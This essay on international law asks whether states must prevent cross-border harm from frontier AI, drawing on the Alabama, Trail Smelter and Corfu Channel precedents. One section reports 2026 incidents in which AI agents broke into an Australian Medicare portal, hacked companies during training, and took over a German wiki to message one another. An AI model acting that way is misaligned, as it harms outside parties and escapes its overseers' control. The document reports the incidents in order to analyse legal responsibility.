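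The *Shenandoah*, by contrast, left London as the *Sea King*, an ordinary merchant steamer, and became a warship only near Madeira. The tribunal found no lack of diligence by Britain up to that point. It held Britain liable, by three votes to two, for what the ship did after a stop at Melbourne, where the authorities had carelessly let it take on extra crew.

### A warship, a rifle or a merchant steamer?

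The *Alabama* resembles case A quite closely. A private company in the host state built something powerful, and other people armed it and used it abroad to harm a third party. The British government's failure was letting the ship leave. The tribunal also rejected Britain's defense that its own statutes were too weak.

But the arbitrators applied rules that the parties had agreed on. Britain accepted these rules only for the arbitration, and stated in the treaty that it did not think they were international law when the ships sailed. The award is therefore weak evidence of what custom required in 1862. The International Law Commission cites the case for the meaning of due diligence, a standard that many rules share, but the duty the arbitrators applied to Britain came from the treaty.

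That duty was also narrow. Neutrality concerns staying out of a particular war, and even a neutral state did not have to stop every dangerous export. British merchants lawfully sold rifles to both sides. A Hague convention of 1907 later obliged a neutral government to use "the means at its disposal" to stop the fitting out of warships, but did not require it to prevent private exports of arms.

A host state would compare weights with the rifles, which its companies may send abroad without the state being responsible for their use. An injured state would compare them with the warship, which was rare, expensive and far more capable than anything the buyer could make. The best match may be the *Sea King*, a ship with many innocent uses that someone could convert at sea. If so, the tribunal's treatment of the *Shenandoah* suggests that a host state is not at fault until it has a specific reason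 for suspicion, and in case B it may never have one.

In his 1862 warnings, Adams could name the ship, the yard and the intended user. A government that hosts an AI developer usually knows only that somebody will try to steal the weights. The equivalent of Adams's letters would be an intelligence report that a particular group had got into a particular developer's network. A government that received such a report and did nothing for five days would have little defence for the delay.

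The Laird yard also sold its ship willingly, while a developer whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime. Case D is closer to the *Alabama* in this respect because the developer releases the weights deliberately, but it releases them to everyone and has no particular reason to suspect any one recipient.

The *South China Sea* arbitration (2016), a more recent case under the law of the sea, avoids some of these difficulties. The Philippines complained about Chinese crews who took endangered giant clams and sea turtles and wrecked coral reefs in the process. The crews did this deliberately, for profit. The tribunal held that China had broken its treaty duty to protect the marine environment because it knew about the practice and tolerated it. China rejects the award, but the tribunal did apply a duty to prevent environmental harm in a case where private people caused the harm intentionally.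 However, the boats flew the Chinese flag, so China had power over the wrongdoers themselves, whereas in case A the host state has power over the developer and perhaps none over the thief.

### The Sandoz fire

The Sandoz spill is an example of a dispute about prevention in which no wrongdoer came between the hazardous activity and the harm. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse full of agricultural chemicals caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. The site had no basin big enough to catch the water from the fire hoses, which washed perhaps 30 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine. The river turned red, and eels and other fish died for hundreds of kilometres downstream, in France and Germany. Switzerland had nobody else to blame and admitted that it had regulated the industry too loosely. Sandoz paid compensation, and no court had to decide what Switzerland owed.

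Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA officer, alleged in 2000 that East German agents had started the warehouse fire on Soviet orders. Nobody has proved it. Even if he was right, the arson would hardly make Switzerland diligent, since the warehouse would still have lacked a basin and Swiss regulation would have been just as loose. A state that requires a basin protects its neighbours however a fire starts.

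This imaginary version of Sandoz is about the best comparison an injured state could find for case A, but the thief in case A contributes more to the harm than the arsonist would have, and the careless host state contributes less. Once the fire released the chemicals, they would have poisoned the Rhine whatever the arsonist wanted. A thief who takes weights still has to use them, and chooses the target and the moment.

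### What the injured state would have to prove

Lawyers usually distinguish factual from legal causation. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, set out the distinction in a March 2026 blog post on AI in cyber operations. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a legal cause if the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. Marques argues that an attacker who exploits a well-known weakness in an AI system does not break the chain of causation, because the state that deployed the system should have expected the attack. He thinks only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break it.

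Marques writes about AI that states themselves deploy and are responsible for from the start. If the same reasoning applies to a private developer's host state, a theft through a carelessly managed staff account would not break the chain of causation, but a theft by methods nobody had seen before might. That seems sensible, but it's one scholar's argument, and no international court has adopted it for AI.

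The injured state may not have to prove causation to establish a breach. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so the injured state has to show what the host state knew or should have found out, what the host state could reasonably have done, and that the host state did not do it, but not that the precaution would have worked. The International Court of Justice made this point in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), about the massacre at Srebrenica. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb leadership and did nothing to restrain it. The Court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide and that it did not matter whether Serbian efforts would have succeeded, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have achieved what one state could not.

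However, the Court required proof of causation for compensation. It was not certain enough that Serbia could have averted the massacre, so it awarded no money and treated its finding of breach as the remedy.

Suppose that the chance of theft in case A is 2% a year, as in the earlier example, and that a security law would have cut it to 0.5%. The law would then have prevented three out of four thefts, and a court might well conclude that it would have prevented this one. If the law would have cut the chance only to 1.5%, it would have prevented one theft in four, and the host state would probably owe nothing, although it had been just as careless. Perversely, this makes compensation hardest to get when the thief is a major intelligence service, which ordinary precautions are least likely to stop.

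This matters less if the aim is to prevent harm. The International Law Commission preferred prevention to compensation partly because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys, which would certainly be true of a pandemic. An injured state can also combine the two approaches by demanding better security now and keeping a record of its demands for a later claim, as the United States did with Adams's letters.

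Many others contribute to the harm in case A besides the host state and the thief. A company rents out the chips, a second state fails to notice what is running on its territory, and the hospital may be using software that it should have updated a year ago. International law does not generally reduce what a careless state owes just because others contributed. In *Corfu Channel* the Court never established who laid the mines, but in December 1949 it ordered Albania to pay Britain's whole assessed loss, about £844,000. It took the same approach in 2022 when it fixed the reparations that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, finding that the existence of other causes did not by itself excuse Uganda from paying.

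The Uganda judgment also reversed the burden of proof for one district, Ituri, which the Ugandan army had occupied. Uganda had to show that its failure to keep order had not caused a given injury there, even if a rebel group had inflicted it. An injured state in case A would want the same reversal, since the evidence about security is in the host state and with the developer. The injured state probably would not get it, because no government controls its AI companies the way an army controls occupied land. The hospital's own negligence could reduce the award.

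*Corfu Channel* is a closer comparison once somebody has discovered the theft. The host state cannot get the weights back, but it can warn other states about the theft, and Albania lost because it failed to warn ships of the mines in its waters. Whether the *Corfu Channel* principle covers computers is disputed.

### The break-ins of 2026

Case C can occur without a thief or a malicious user, and after 2026 it is hardly hypothetical. Other incidents came before and after OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face.

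AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and turned it into a message board for one another, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, dates the activity to May and June. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found it in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents online. They linked it to OpenAI because many agents had signed with names suggesting the company and because OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks. The company said it could not respond to a report it had not yet seen.

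The Australian incident was more serious because the target belonged to a government. On 18 June (the 19th in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching the country's spending on medicines tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI told the agency in charge that its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, took passwords or deleted anything. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was internal, still in training, and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

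OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Australia (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It found the breach while reviewing past training and test runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. It notified Australia by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff did not see the email until the next day. OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and apparently did not mention the breach (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

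Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that a version of its model Claude had hacked three companies during training, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude. Hashim reports that Google's models hacked other companies in May. Google found out in July, and the *Wall Street Journal* made it public in September. Researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs that OpenAI agents had been trying to get into websites from 6 March until at least 16 September.

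No one has reported that a model's weights left the developer's control in any of these incidents, so they were not strictly weight escapes, and the developer could still stop the model once it noticed. But noticing took a long time. The company did not know about the Australian breach for almost eight weeks, so a government that relies on its AI companies to report such incidents could not have learned of it sooner.

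### Across a border, but was the harm significant?

Transboundary harm does not require a shared border, so harm in Australia qualifies if the state of origin is the United States, where OpenAI is based. But the agents may have run elsewhere. The researchers traced much of the activity on the German wiki to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has data centres in many countries. If an agent ran in a third country, that country would also be a state of origin, though its government might not know it.

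| Incident | Harm in another state? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Probably | No: spoiled pages and a moderator's time |
| Australian portal | Yes | Probably not: some non-public data and the cost of investigating |
| Hugging Face | Partly, since the company has offices in New York and Paris | Arguable, depending on what the response cost |
| Companies hacked by Anthropic's and Google's models | Only if they or their servers were abroad | Unclear |

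The Articles require a real, measurable detrimental effect. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, call the scope of the Medicare breach significant because most Australians deal with the agency, but the number of people who use an agency does not measure how the breach affected them. The portal was separate from the system that holds patients' records, and Albanese said there were no "broader compromises" to the government's network.

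Australia's most measurable loss was the work of finding out what had happened, which Stone complains OpenAI left to Australian officials. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, which must have cost a fair amount of public money. *Trail Smelter* weakens Australia's case for counting that money as harm. The United States claimed the cost of investigating the fumes, but the tribunal refused to award it in 1938 because the two governments' agreement covered only damage caused by the smelter. Another tribunal could decide differently, since that ruling depended on the agreement's wording. Even so, a few months of officials' time is weak evidence of significant harm.

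The injured state can make a better argument from risk, because a near miss is good evidence of what might happen. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal while looking up spending figures could presumably break into a hospital's booking system while looking up waiting times. The incidents show that intrusions during training and testing are fairly common, but not how often one would do serious damage. All of those reported so far were fairly harmless, and there are too few cases to tell whether that was luck or whether models pursuing routine tasks seldom break anything important.

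### Harm that nobody intended

A lawyer for Australia might drop the claim of damage and argue instead that the intrusion violated Australia's sovereignty. Van Benthem (2026), in EJIL:Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, examines that possibility, among others. She takes the two grounds for a violation from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. A state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes the other's territorial integrity, or if it interferes with or takes over inherently governmental functions. Some governments deny that any such free-standing rule exists, but Van Benthem assumes that it does.

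Her concern is harm that nobody wanted, knew about or could reliably have predicted. She notes that the 2026 incidents were between companies, or between a company and a government, and asks what would happen if a state's own AI were involved. For example, a model that a state uses to defend its networks might mount an operation inside another state without its deployers' knowledge. Whether the first state has then broken the law depends partly on whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires any element of intent.

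The general law of state responsibility does not require intent. Unless a particular rule makes intent or knowledge part of the wrong, only the state's act matters. A state is also responsible for its officials when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd to hold it less responsible for its software. So if the sovereignty rule requires neither intent nor knowledge, a defence ministry could not excuse itself by saying that its model had behaved unexpectedly.

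None of this gives Australia a sovereignty claim against the United States, because the duty to respect sovereignty binds states, and OpenAI is a private company that was training its own model for its own purposes. Albanese could complain to the company, but to make a legal complaint against the American government he would have to argue that it had failed to supervise OpenAI, which is a question of due diligence. The facts also fit the two grounds poorly, since the agent read some data and left a small test file, and the portal apparently kept publishing its statistics as before.

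### No thief, but still no physical link

A host state would not have a strong argument that the model was the intervening wrongdoer and that its unprompted decision broke the chain of causation, as a burglar's would. International law does not recognise a model as a person with duties of its own, and in the Australian case the model was carrying out a research task on the company's behalf when it broke in. A guard dog that gets over the fence and bites a neighbour is a closer comparison than a burglar.

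In Case C, therefore, the injured state avoids the hardest argument about causation, but it must still show physical consequences. In Germany the agents altered text on web pages, and in Australia an agent copied data. Even the middle reading of article 1 excludes both incidents, because no equipment failed and nobody was hurt. A government in Australia's position that wanted to hold the United States to a duty of prevention would do better to rely on the unwritten no-harm rule, if that rule extends to computers.

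## Whether customary law covers harm done through computers

A government in Australia's position cannot show the physical consequences that article 1 of the 2001 Articles requires, but customary law is not limited by that article's wording. Custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and for more than a decade governments have argued, at the United Nations and in published statements, about whether a state must stop people from using its territory to hack others. Hardly any of them had AI in mind, but a duty to stop ransomware gangs would be hard to limit to hacking by humans.

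Two customary rules might apply. The Corfu Channel principle forbids a state to knowingly allow acts on its territory that are contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule covers significant harm, whether or not it infringes anyone's rights. Writers on cyberattacks often merge the two, but the difference matters because governments have mostly endorsed the Corfu Channel principle, while a claim about escaped model weights usually depends on the no-harm rule.

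### The argument that the old duties already apply

*Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) makes the fullest case for applying both rules to computers. The same two lawyers wrote the later chapter on AI. They think the debate had stuck on the wrong question, which was whether states had agreed to a special rule called "cyber due diligence". They argue that due diligence is a standard of care that belongs to other duties, and that several of those duties cover computers without a special rule. They list the Corfu Channel principle, the no-harm rule, the obligation to protect human rights and the law of armed conflict, and call the result a patchwork. The Japanese government, which considers due diligence binding, paid for the research.

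The argument depends on the claim that international law applies to new technology by default. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict covers all weapons, including future ones. No government would say that its duty to protect foreign embassies ends if the intruders use malware. So if a state may not let people use its territory against other states, the same rule covers its servers, unless states have agreed on an exception.

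Most of the dispute is about whether customary law has a general rule on harm to other states or only separate rules on rivers, embassies and neutral ports. If there is a general rule, a sceptical government must show that states exempted computers from it. Otherwise, the injured state must show that states have made another separate rule for computers.

Supporters of a general rule can quote impressive passages from several decisions. In the *Island of Palmas* award of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber held that a state's territorial sovereignty carries an obligation to protect other states' rights there. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal referred to a duty to protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals", and considered precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners as well as pollution. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court traced the environmental duty of prevention back to *Corfu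 Channel*.

But the *Trail Smelter* phrase comes from a professor's textbook. The tribunal quoted it and then said the real difficulty was deciding what counts as an injurious act. Canada had not disputed the general principle. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a meeting of experts at Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that Albania had also conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*. The two most quoted statements of the general rule therefore come from cases in which it was not in dispute, which reduces their weight as precedents. But a state's acceptance of a principle that is about to make it lose a case is fairly good evidence that states considered the principle law.

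More recent practice also supports this view. In April 2020, the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against people launching cyberattacks from its territory, "consistent with international law". Twelve other countries endorsed the statement, including Turkey, Norway and Ukraine.

Some lawyers prefer to treat cyberattacks as a matter of compensation. Beatrice Walton, in a 2017 article on "transboundary torts", and Rebecca Crootof, who writes of "international cybertorts", focus on attacks too mild to count as force or coercive intervention. The no-harm rule may be the only rule that covers these attacks, because it applies even when no one has acted unlawfully. On this view, which Coco and de Souza Dias share, a state is liable to pay for harm that began in its territory, and breaks the law only if it refuses to pay. Governments might find this easier to accept,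 since they could pay without admitting a wrong.

In case A, the tort model would suit everyone fairly well after the attack, but it would give the injured state no legal complaint beforehand, however careless the host state was. It also fits recent law poorly. The International Law Commission treated failure to take preventive measures as a possible breach in itself. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken the separate duty to assess the environmental impact of a road, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. An injured state that wants stronger security for model weights would do better to rely on those authorities than on the tort model.

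### Anxiety, relocation and lost revenue

Coco and Dias argue in their AI chapter that practice already extends the no-harm rule to some non-physical harm. They give three examples, all from surveys that the UN Secretariat prepared for the Commission: revenue lost because a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population.

The boundary example rests on Judge Philip Jessup's separate opinion in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), in which Germany disputed with Denmark and the Netherlands how the seabed should be divided. A seabed boundary determines which state owns the oil, so a state that loses revenue because of the boundary has not been harmed by a hazardous activity in a neighboring state. One judge's opinion is also not state practice.

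The other two examples come from surveys of liability regimes, meaning the treaties and laws that settle who pays after an accident. A state that agrees to pay for a particular loss under a nuclear treaty has not accepted a duty that covers every activity. People who are anxious about a reactor fear radiation, which is physical, and populations usually have to move because their homes have become physically unsafe. The 2001 Articles already allow for financial and other losses that follow from a physical event. At most, the examples show that the harm need not be physical. They do not show that the law covers harm whose cause is not physical, which is the difficulty with model weights.

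Two treaties in the chapter are better evidence because they deal with non-physical causes. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, to which nearly every state belongs, addresses electrical equipment in one country that disrupts telecommunications in another. Read literally, it could apply to a data centre whose AI model disabled a foreign telephone network, though the drafters were probably thinking of electrical interference. A 1936 convention on broadcasting required its parties to prevent broadcasts that incited war or contained false statements likely to harm international understanding.

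But these two treaties can support either side. They may apply a general customary rule, or states may have written them because custom did not already cover radio signals.

It is also unclear where the wider rule would stop. Coco and Dias think a state might break it by letting people run AI-enabled disinformation campaigns against another state's population. Many governments would object to that, since it would make them answer to foreign states for what people say online. The Commission limited its subject by requiring physical consequences. A customary rule without that requirement would need a different limit, perhaps that the damage must come from the operation of a program and not from people's reactions to what they read.

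### What a government ought to have known

The Corfu Channel principle applies only to what a state "knowingly" allows. Coco and Dias read "knowingly" to include constructive knowledge, meaning what the state should have known. The judgment gives this reading some support, because the Court said that control over territory does not by itself show that a state "necessarily knew, or ought to have known" of an unlawful act there. This suggests that either kind of knowledge would have been enough if Britain had proved it.

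They then apply the idea to AI. AI systems' failures in situations they were not trained for are well documented, so a state that allows their use in such situations can be taken to know that harm may follow. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another state, although the software was not trained to recognise those groups.

The chapter was written in July 2021, when nearly all AI systems did one narrow task, and its reasoning is out of date. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal did so because they were good at using computers, not because they faced situations they couldn't handle. It is also hard to say which situations lie outside a general-purpose model's training. The record of past incidents is a better basis for constructive knowledge. Since the summer of 2026, the American government has known which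 companies' models have attacked outsiders and roughly what the models were doing at the time.

A general awareness that AI sometimes goes wrong would probably not meet the knowledge requirement. The question in *Corfu Channel* was whether Albania knew about one particular minefield. Coco and de Souza Dias argue in their earlier article that the principle applies only when a state knows of a serious risk of an unlawful operation, though the operation need not be imminent. They think a state must have the basic institutions that would allow it to find out about such risks, but is not obliged to look for them.

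The no-harm rule is more demanding. The Commission's version requires a state to keep up with technological change, and new scientific knowledge that reveals a risk can trigger the duty to prevent harm.

Diplomats have settled on a narrower test than either. In 2021 a UN group of government experts wrote that a state is expected to act when it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of wrongful activity, as UNIDIR reports. New Zealand has said that any binding duty should require actual knowledge. An injured state can strengthen its case by giving notice. If it tells the US government that a developer's agents are attacking its hospitals, the US government cannot later claim that it did not know.

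### Whose territory did the attacker use?

In case A, thieves steal a model's weights from a developer in the first state, run them on rented chips in a second, and attack hospitals in a third. The Corfu Channel principle applies most naturally to the second state, since the attack comes from there. The only thing that happened in the first state was a theft from the developer.

The injured state might reply that the theft was part of preparing the attack. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026), a post on cyberattacks and the duty of prevention, includes preparing and planning harmful acts in what a state may not knowingly allow. But a thief who works over the internet may never enter the developer's country, and the host state might learn of the theft only after the copy was abroad.

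The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international lawyers, would weaken the principle further. Most such debates start from its Rule 6, which obliges a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences. The manual interprets this duty as covering operations that are under way or at most imminent, and rejects a general duty to prevent future ones. If someone attacks with stolen weights, a duty that begins when the attack begins gives the developer's neighbours almost no protection, because by then the developer's state can no longer shut the model down.

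Coco and de Souza Dias object that the reasons given by the manual's experts, the speed of cyberattacks and privacy, are poor. They argue that a flexible duty never demands the impossible, and that states already do a good deal of preventive work, such as monitoring networks for threats and publishing warnings about vulnerabilities. China, Britain and Japan have laws or official strategies on threat monitoring. This practice shows that prevention is feasible, but it is less persuasive as evidence of custom, because governments monitor networks mainly to protect themselves, and custom requires them to act out of a sense of legal duty.

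The table compares the two rules, assuming for the sake of argument that the no-harm rule does extend to computers.

| | Corfu Channel principle | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone uses the state's territory for an act contrary to another state's rights | An activity in the state involves a risk of significant harm abroad |
| Type of harm | Infringement of a right, with or without physical damage | Harm to persons, property or the environment |
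| Threshold | None in the judgment; the *Tallinn Manual* adds serious consequences | Significant harm, including a low probability of disaster |
| Knowledge | The state knew or should have known of the act; some governments accept only actual knowledge | The state should have foreseen the risk |
| Case A: cyberattacks with stolen weights | Weak against the developer's state, stronger against the state where the thieves rent chips | Applies |
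| Case B: a pathogen | Weak against the developer's state, stronger against the state where someone makes the pathogen | Applies |
| Case C: a model breaks into foreign systems | Strong if the state knew or had notice and the intrusion infringed a right | Applies if the likely damage is significant |
| Case D: published weights | Very weak, since publication infringes no other state's rights | Applies if the release adds a significant risk |

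Even in case C, the Corfu Channel principle may not cover minor intrusions, because it applies only to acts contrary to another state's rights. Coco and de Souza Dias accept that temporarily defacing an unimportant government website may infringe nobody's rights, and some lawyers say the same about copying data. The agents in Germany spoiled the pages of a wiki, and the agent in Australia copied data, so a host state could argue that neither intrusion was contrary to a state's rights. That argument would be much harder to make about an attack that disabled a hospital.

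Case B does not depend on whether the no-harm rule covers computers, because a pathogen that crosses a border is a physical danger. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the environment represents, among other things, "the very health of human beings", so an injured state could argue that a man-made epidemic is similar to pollution. But the Court was explaining why the environment matters, and it did not say that every threat to health is an environmental one. State practice does not help the argument either. When COVID-19 spread from China in 2020, politicians in several countries demanded compensation, but no government took the matter to an international court.

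### The argument that there is too little practice

Sceptics generally accept that states have many particular duties of care, but deny that anyone has shown a general duty underlying them. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* sorts the established duties into groups: cross-border environmental damage, neutrality in war, treaties against particular crimes such as genocide and torture, and obligations to stop specific acts on a state's own territory, such as the financing of terrorism. Each has its own source and content. The paper quotes the lawyers Krieger, Peters and Kreuzer, who call due diligence "necessarily ancillary" to some other obligation. It also cites a 2019 article by Neil McDonald, who observes that states before the International Court of Justice rely on specific rules and do not plead a general duty of diligence.

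In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation, outside particular treaties and fields, to prevent others from violating international law. Sceptics often quote this passage, but it does not decide the question against the injured state.

Sceptics also read *Corfu Channel* narrowly. The legal scholar Sarah Heathcote argues that the earlier cases recognised a duty of diligence only towards established rights, such as the right of ships to innocent passage through the Corfu strait. On her reading, a state would first have to identify a right that the hackers infringed. That is difficult when governments disagree about whether respect for sovereignty is a rule of its own.

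In 2015 UN experts agreed on a voluntary norm that a state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to break international law from its territory using computers, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. Britain argues that states would hardly have described this as a non-binding norm if they thought the law already required it.

The word "should" is weaker evidence against an obligation than Britain suggests. Another norm on the same list says that a state "should not" damage critical infrastructure contrary to its obligations under international law. States must obey their legal obligations, so "should" cannot mean that no obligation exists. The wording Britain cites does show that the experts could not all agree on "must".

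Some of the resistance is practical. A poor state may fear that it cannot meet the standard, and civil liberties groups worry that governments would use the duty to justify monitoring everyone's traffic. A binding rule would also expose a careless state to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. For example, if the United States neglected a legal duty to protect model weights, a state whose hospitals were harmed as a result could perhaps suspend some of its treaty commitments to the United States until security improved. A country with many frontier developers therefore has reason to prefer a non-binding norm.

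### Where governments stand

Finland, France and the Netherlands are among the clearest supporters of a binding duty of due diligence. Finland says that states may not knowingly allow activities on their territory that seriously harm other states, "whether using ICTs or otherwise". France says the duty covers the acts of private hackers within its jurisdiction. The Netherlands calls due diligence an obligation in its own right, though only for sufficiently serious consequences, and admits that not every country agrees. By 2023 more than 25 states had described the duty as binding, including Germany, Japan, Italy, Norway, Switzerland and Costa Rica. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of a guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, also lists Australia. In 2024 the African Union and the European Union each included due diligence in a common position on the international law of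 cyberspace, so dozens more governments now support the duty at least nominally.

The opponents do not all say the same thing:

- Israel finds the concept useful in fields such as environmental law, according to CCDCOE, but denies that it is a binding rule for cyber operations at present.
- The United Kingdom sees too little practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. It therefore says nothing definite about a general rule.
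- New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that a cyber-specific obligation exists.
- Canada has reserved its position while it studies the matter, and describes the duty as an expectation.
- Argentina has said that no obligation of due diligence exists in cybersecurity.
- The United States goes furthest, since it has not found the practice to support due diligence as a general obligation at all.

These positions have hardly changed. Okwori reported in November 2026 that Israel, Canada and Britain still treat the duty as voluntary, and UNIDIR wrote in June that interpretations continue to diverge. A UN working group on cybersecurity (the OEWG), open to all states, met from 2021 to 2025, and its final report reaffirmed 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft report did not adequately reflect their discussions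 of due diligence. Canada, at least, seems to want due diligence discussed even though it has not accepted it as a legal duty.

Supporters outnumber opponents, but a majority of states is not enough to establish custom. The International Court of Justice has said that practice should include the states whose interests a rule specially affects. For frontier AI, these states surely include the United States, which hosts several of the leading developers, and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. China hosts the strongest developers of open-weight models, and *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* names it on neither side.

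The United States might also claim to be a persistent objector, a state that escapes a new customary rule because it objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming. That claim would work against a new rule for cyberspace but badly against an old general rule, since an objection made in the 2020s comes about seventy years after *Corfu Channel*. The American position is also somewhat ironic, because the United States was the complaining party in both the *Alabama* arbitration and *Trail Smelter*.

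The supporters' statements weaken a claim about weights. Most of them cite *Corfu Channel*. Of the more than 25 states that had called the duty binding by 2023, only Costa Rica and Norway referred to transboundary harm. That count may be slightly low, since Finland's reference to activities that cause "serious harm" sounds more like the no-harm rule than like *Corfu Channel*. Even so, the no-harm rule, which best covers cases A, B and D, has the least support among governments.

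### What the climate opinion added

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the strongest recent authority on prevention, and parts of it would help an injured state. The Court held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies that emit greenhouse gases, even if their emissions are not attributed to it, because the breach is the state's own lack of care. A state that hosts reckless AI developers would be in a comparable position, and under the opinion the duty of prevention would still apply even though the developers are privately owned.

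Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, concludes that the Court appears to have turned due diligence from a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. That seems right for the climate, but whether it also holds for harm done through computers depends on what the standard attaches to.

Oyarzábal recounts that several states asked the Court for a broader rule during the proceedings. They argued that due diligence has an independent legal character, needs no minimum level of harm, and extends beyond the environment. If the Court had agreed, the injured states in cases A to D would have had a strong authority to cite. But when the Court stated the customary duty, it referred only to significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. It did not say that the duty ends there, and it had been asked only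 about climate change, so its silence on other kinds of harm shows little either way.

### The Commission's unfinished answer

The International Law Commission could settle much of this, though not soon. The first report by its Special Rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, reviews material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century and sets out questions to examine. The Commission's page for its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) lists no draft text on due diligence, and the Commission does not meet again until 26 April 2027. Its work on liability for lawful but dangerous activities took 23 years to produce the 2001 Articles.

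In *La diligence due en droit international*, the French version of her proposal for the topic, Ridings (2024) traces the duty in the case law to the fairly broad idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that injure other states' rights and interests or cause them damage. The word "interests" matters because a state attacked by hackers can nearly always point to an interest that was harmed, even though it may be disputed whether the state had a right.

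Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its more detailed form in environmental law, with the threshold of significant harm and the requirement of an impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. This arrangement would suit an injured state in case A, which would not have to argue that a hospital's computers are part of the environment. It would leave open what the no-harm rule requires outside environmental law.

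He also warned against copying environmental rules into fields where they fit badly. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, discontinued its study group on due diligence for lack of a method that worked across fields. The Commission may face the same problem.

### A duty to watch, and the silence about weights

To partly solve the problem of knowledge, Okwori proposes that the duty to prevent cyber harm include a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure, since a state cannot stop what it does not notice. Okwori acknowledges that this raises questions about privacy and about what poorer states can afford, but defers them.

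The proposal overstates present law. In 2021 the UN experts expected states to take feasible steps to detect and stop wrongful activity, but did not ask them to monitor everything on their territory. Governments that reject this basic duty are unlikely to accept an addition to it. The proposal also treats *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* as sources of a single obligation, which makes it easy to apply the vigilance required by one rule to the other.

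The two practical objections are much weaker for frontier AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, and most of them are in rich countries. A government could ask those companies about their security and their test incidents without reading anybody's email, though it would not learn about intrusions the companies had missed.

No state appears to have claimed that another state owes it a legal duty to secure AI weights. Governments often make legal complaints in private, so an unpublished claim may exist, but the public record from 2026 suggests otherwise. Australia had good reason to make a related claim after the Medicare breach, and its published position on cyberspace holds that a state has responsibilities to ensure that activities on its territory do not harm others. Yet it complained publicly about OpenAI rather than another state. Nine days after the breach became public, Van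 Benthem still wrote on EJIL:Talk! that such incidents might affect relations between states in the future.

Some governments have begun to protect AI infrastructure under their own laws. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to class them as essential services. Van Benthem notes that such designations can oblige operators to reduce risks and report incidents, which may make model weights harder to steal. But these rules are weak evidence of customary law, because Britain adopted them to protect its own economy and public services, and it continues to deny that international law requires it to take similar care in cyberspace to protect those of other states.

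## What the duties would require, and whether they could work for AI

If a court held that frontier AI development falls under the duty of prevention, Articles 4 to 17 of the 2001 Articles would be the best available guide to what the host state has to do. They suit fixed installations that take years to build and mostly threaten a few neighbours. But frontier developers release new models every few months, and a stolen copy can do harm anywhere.

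### Permission to train, keep and publish

Under article 6, the host state must require developers to get its permission before they start a hazardous activity or make a major change to one. The state can choose the form of permission, such as a separate licence for each model or a general licence for any developer that meets its security rules. The International Law Commission explains that when private companies carry out the activity, the state has to set up suitable rules and apply them, through inspections or other monitoring. It doesn't have to guard the servers itself. The developer generally pays for the precautions.

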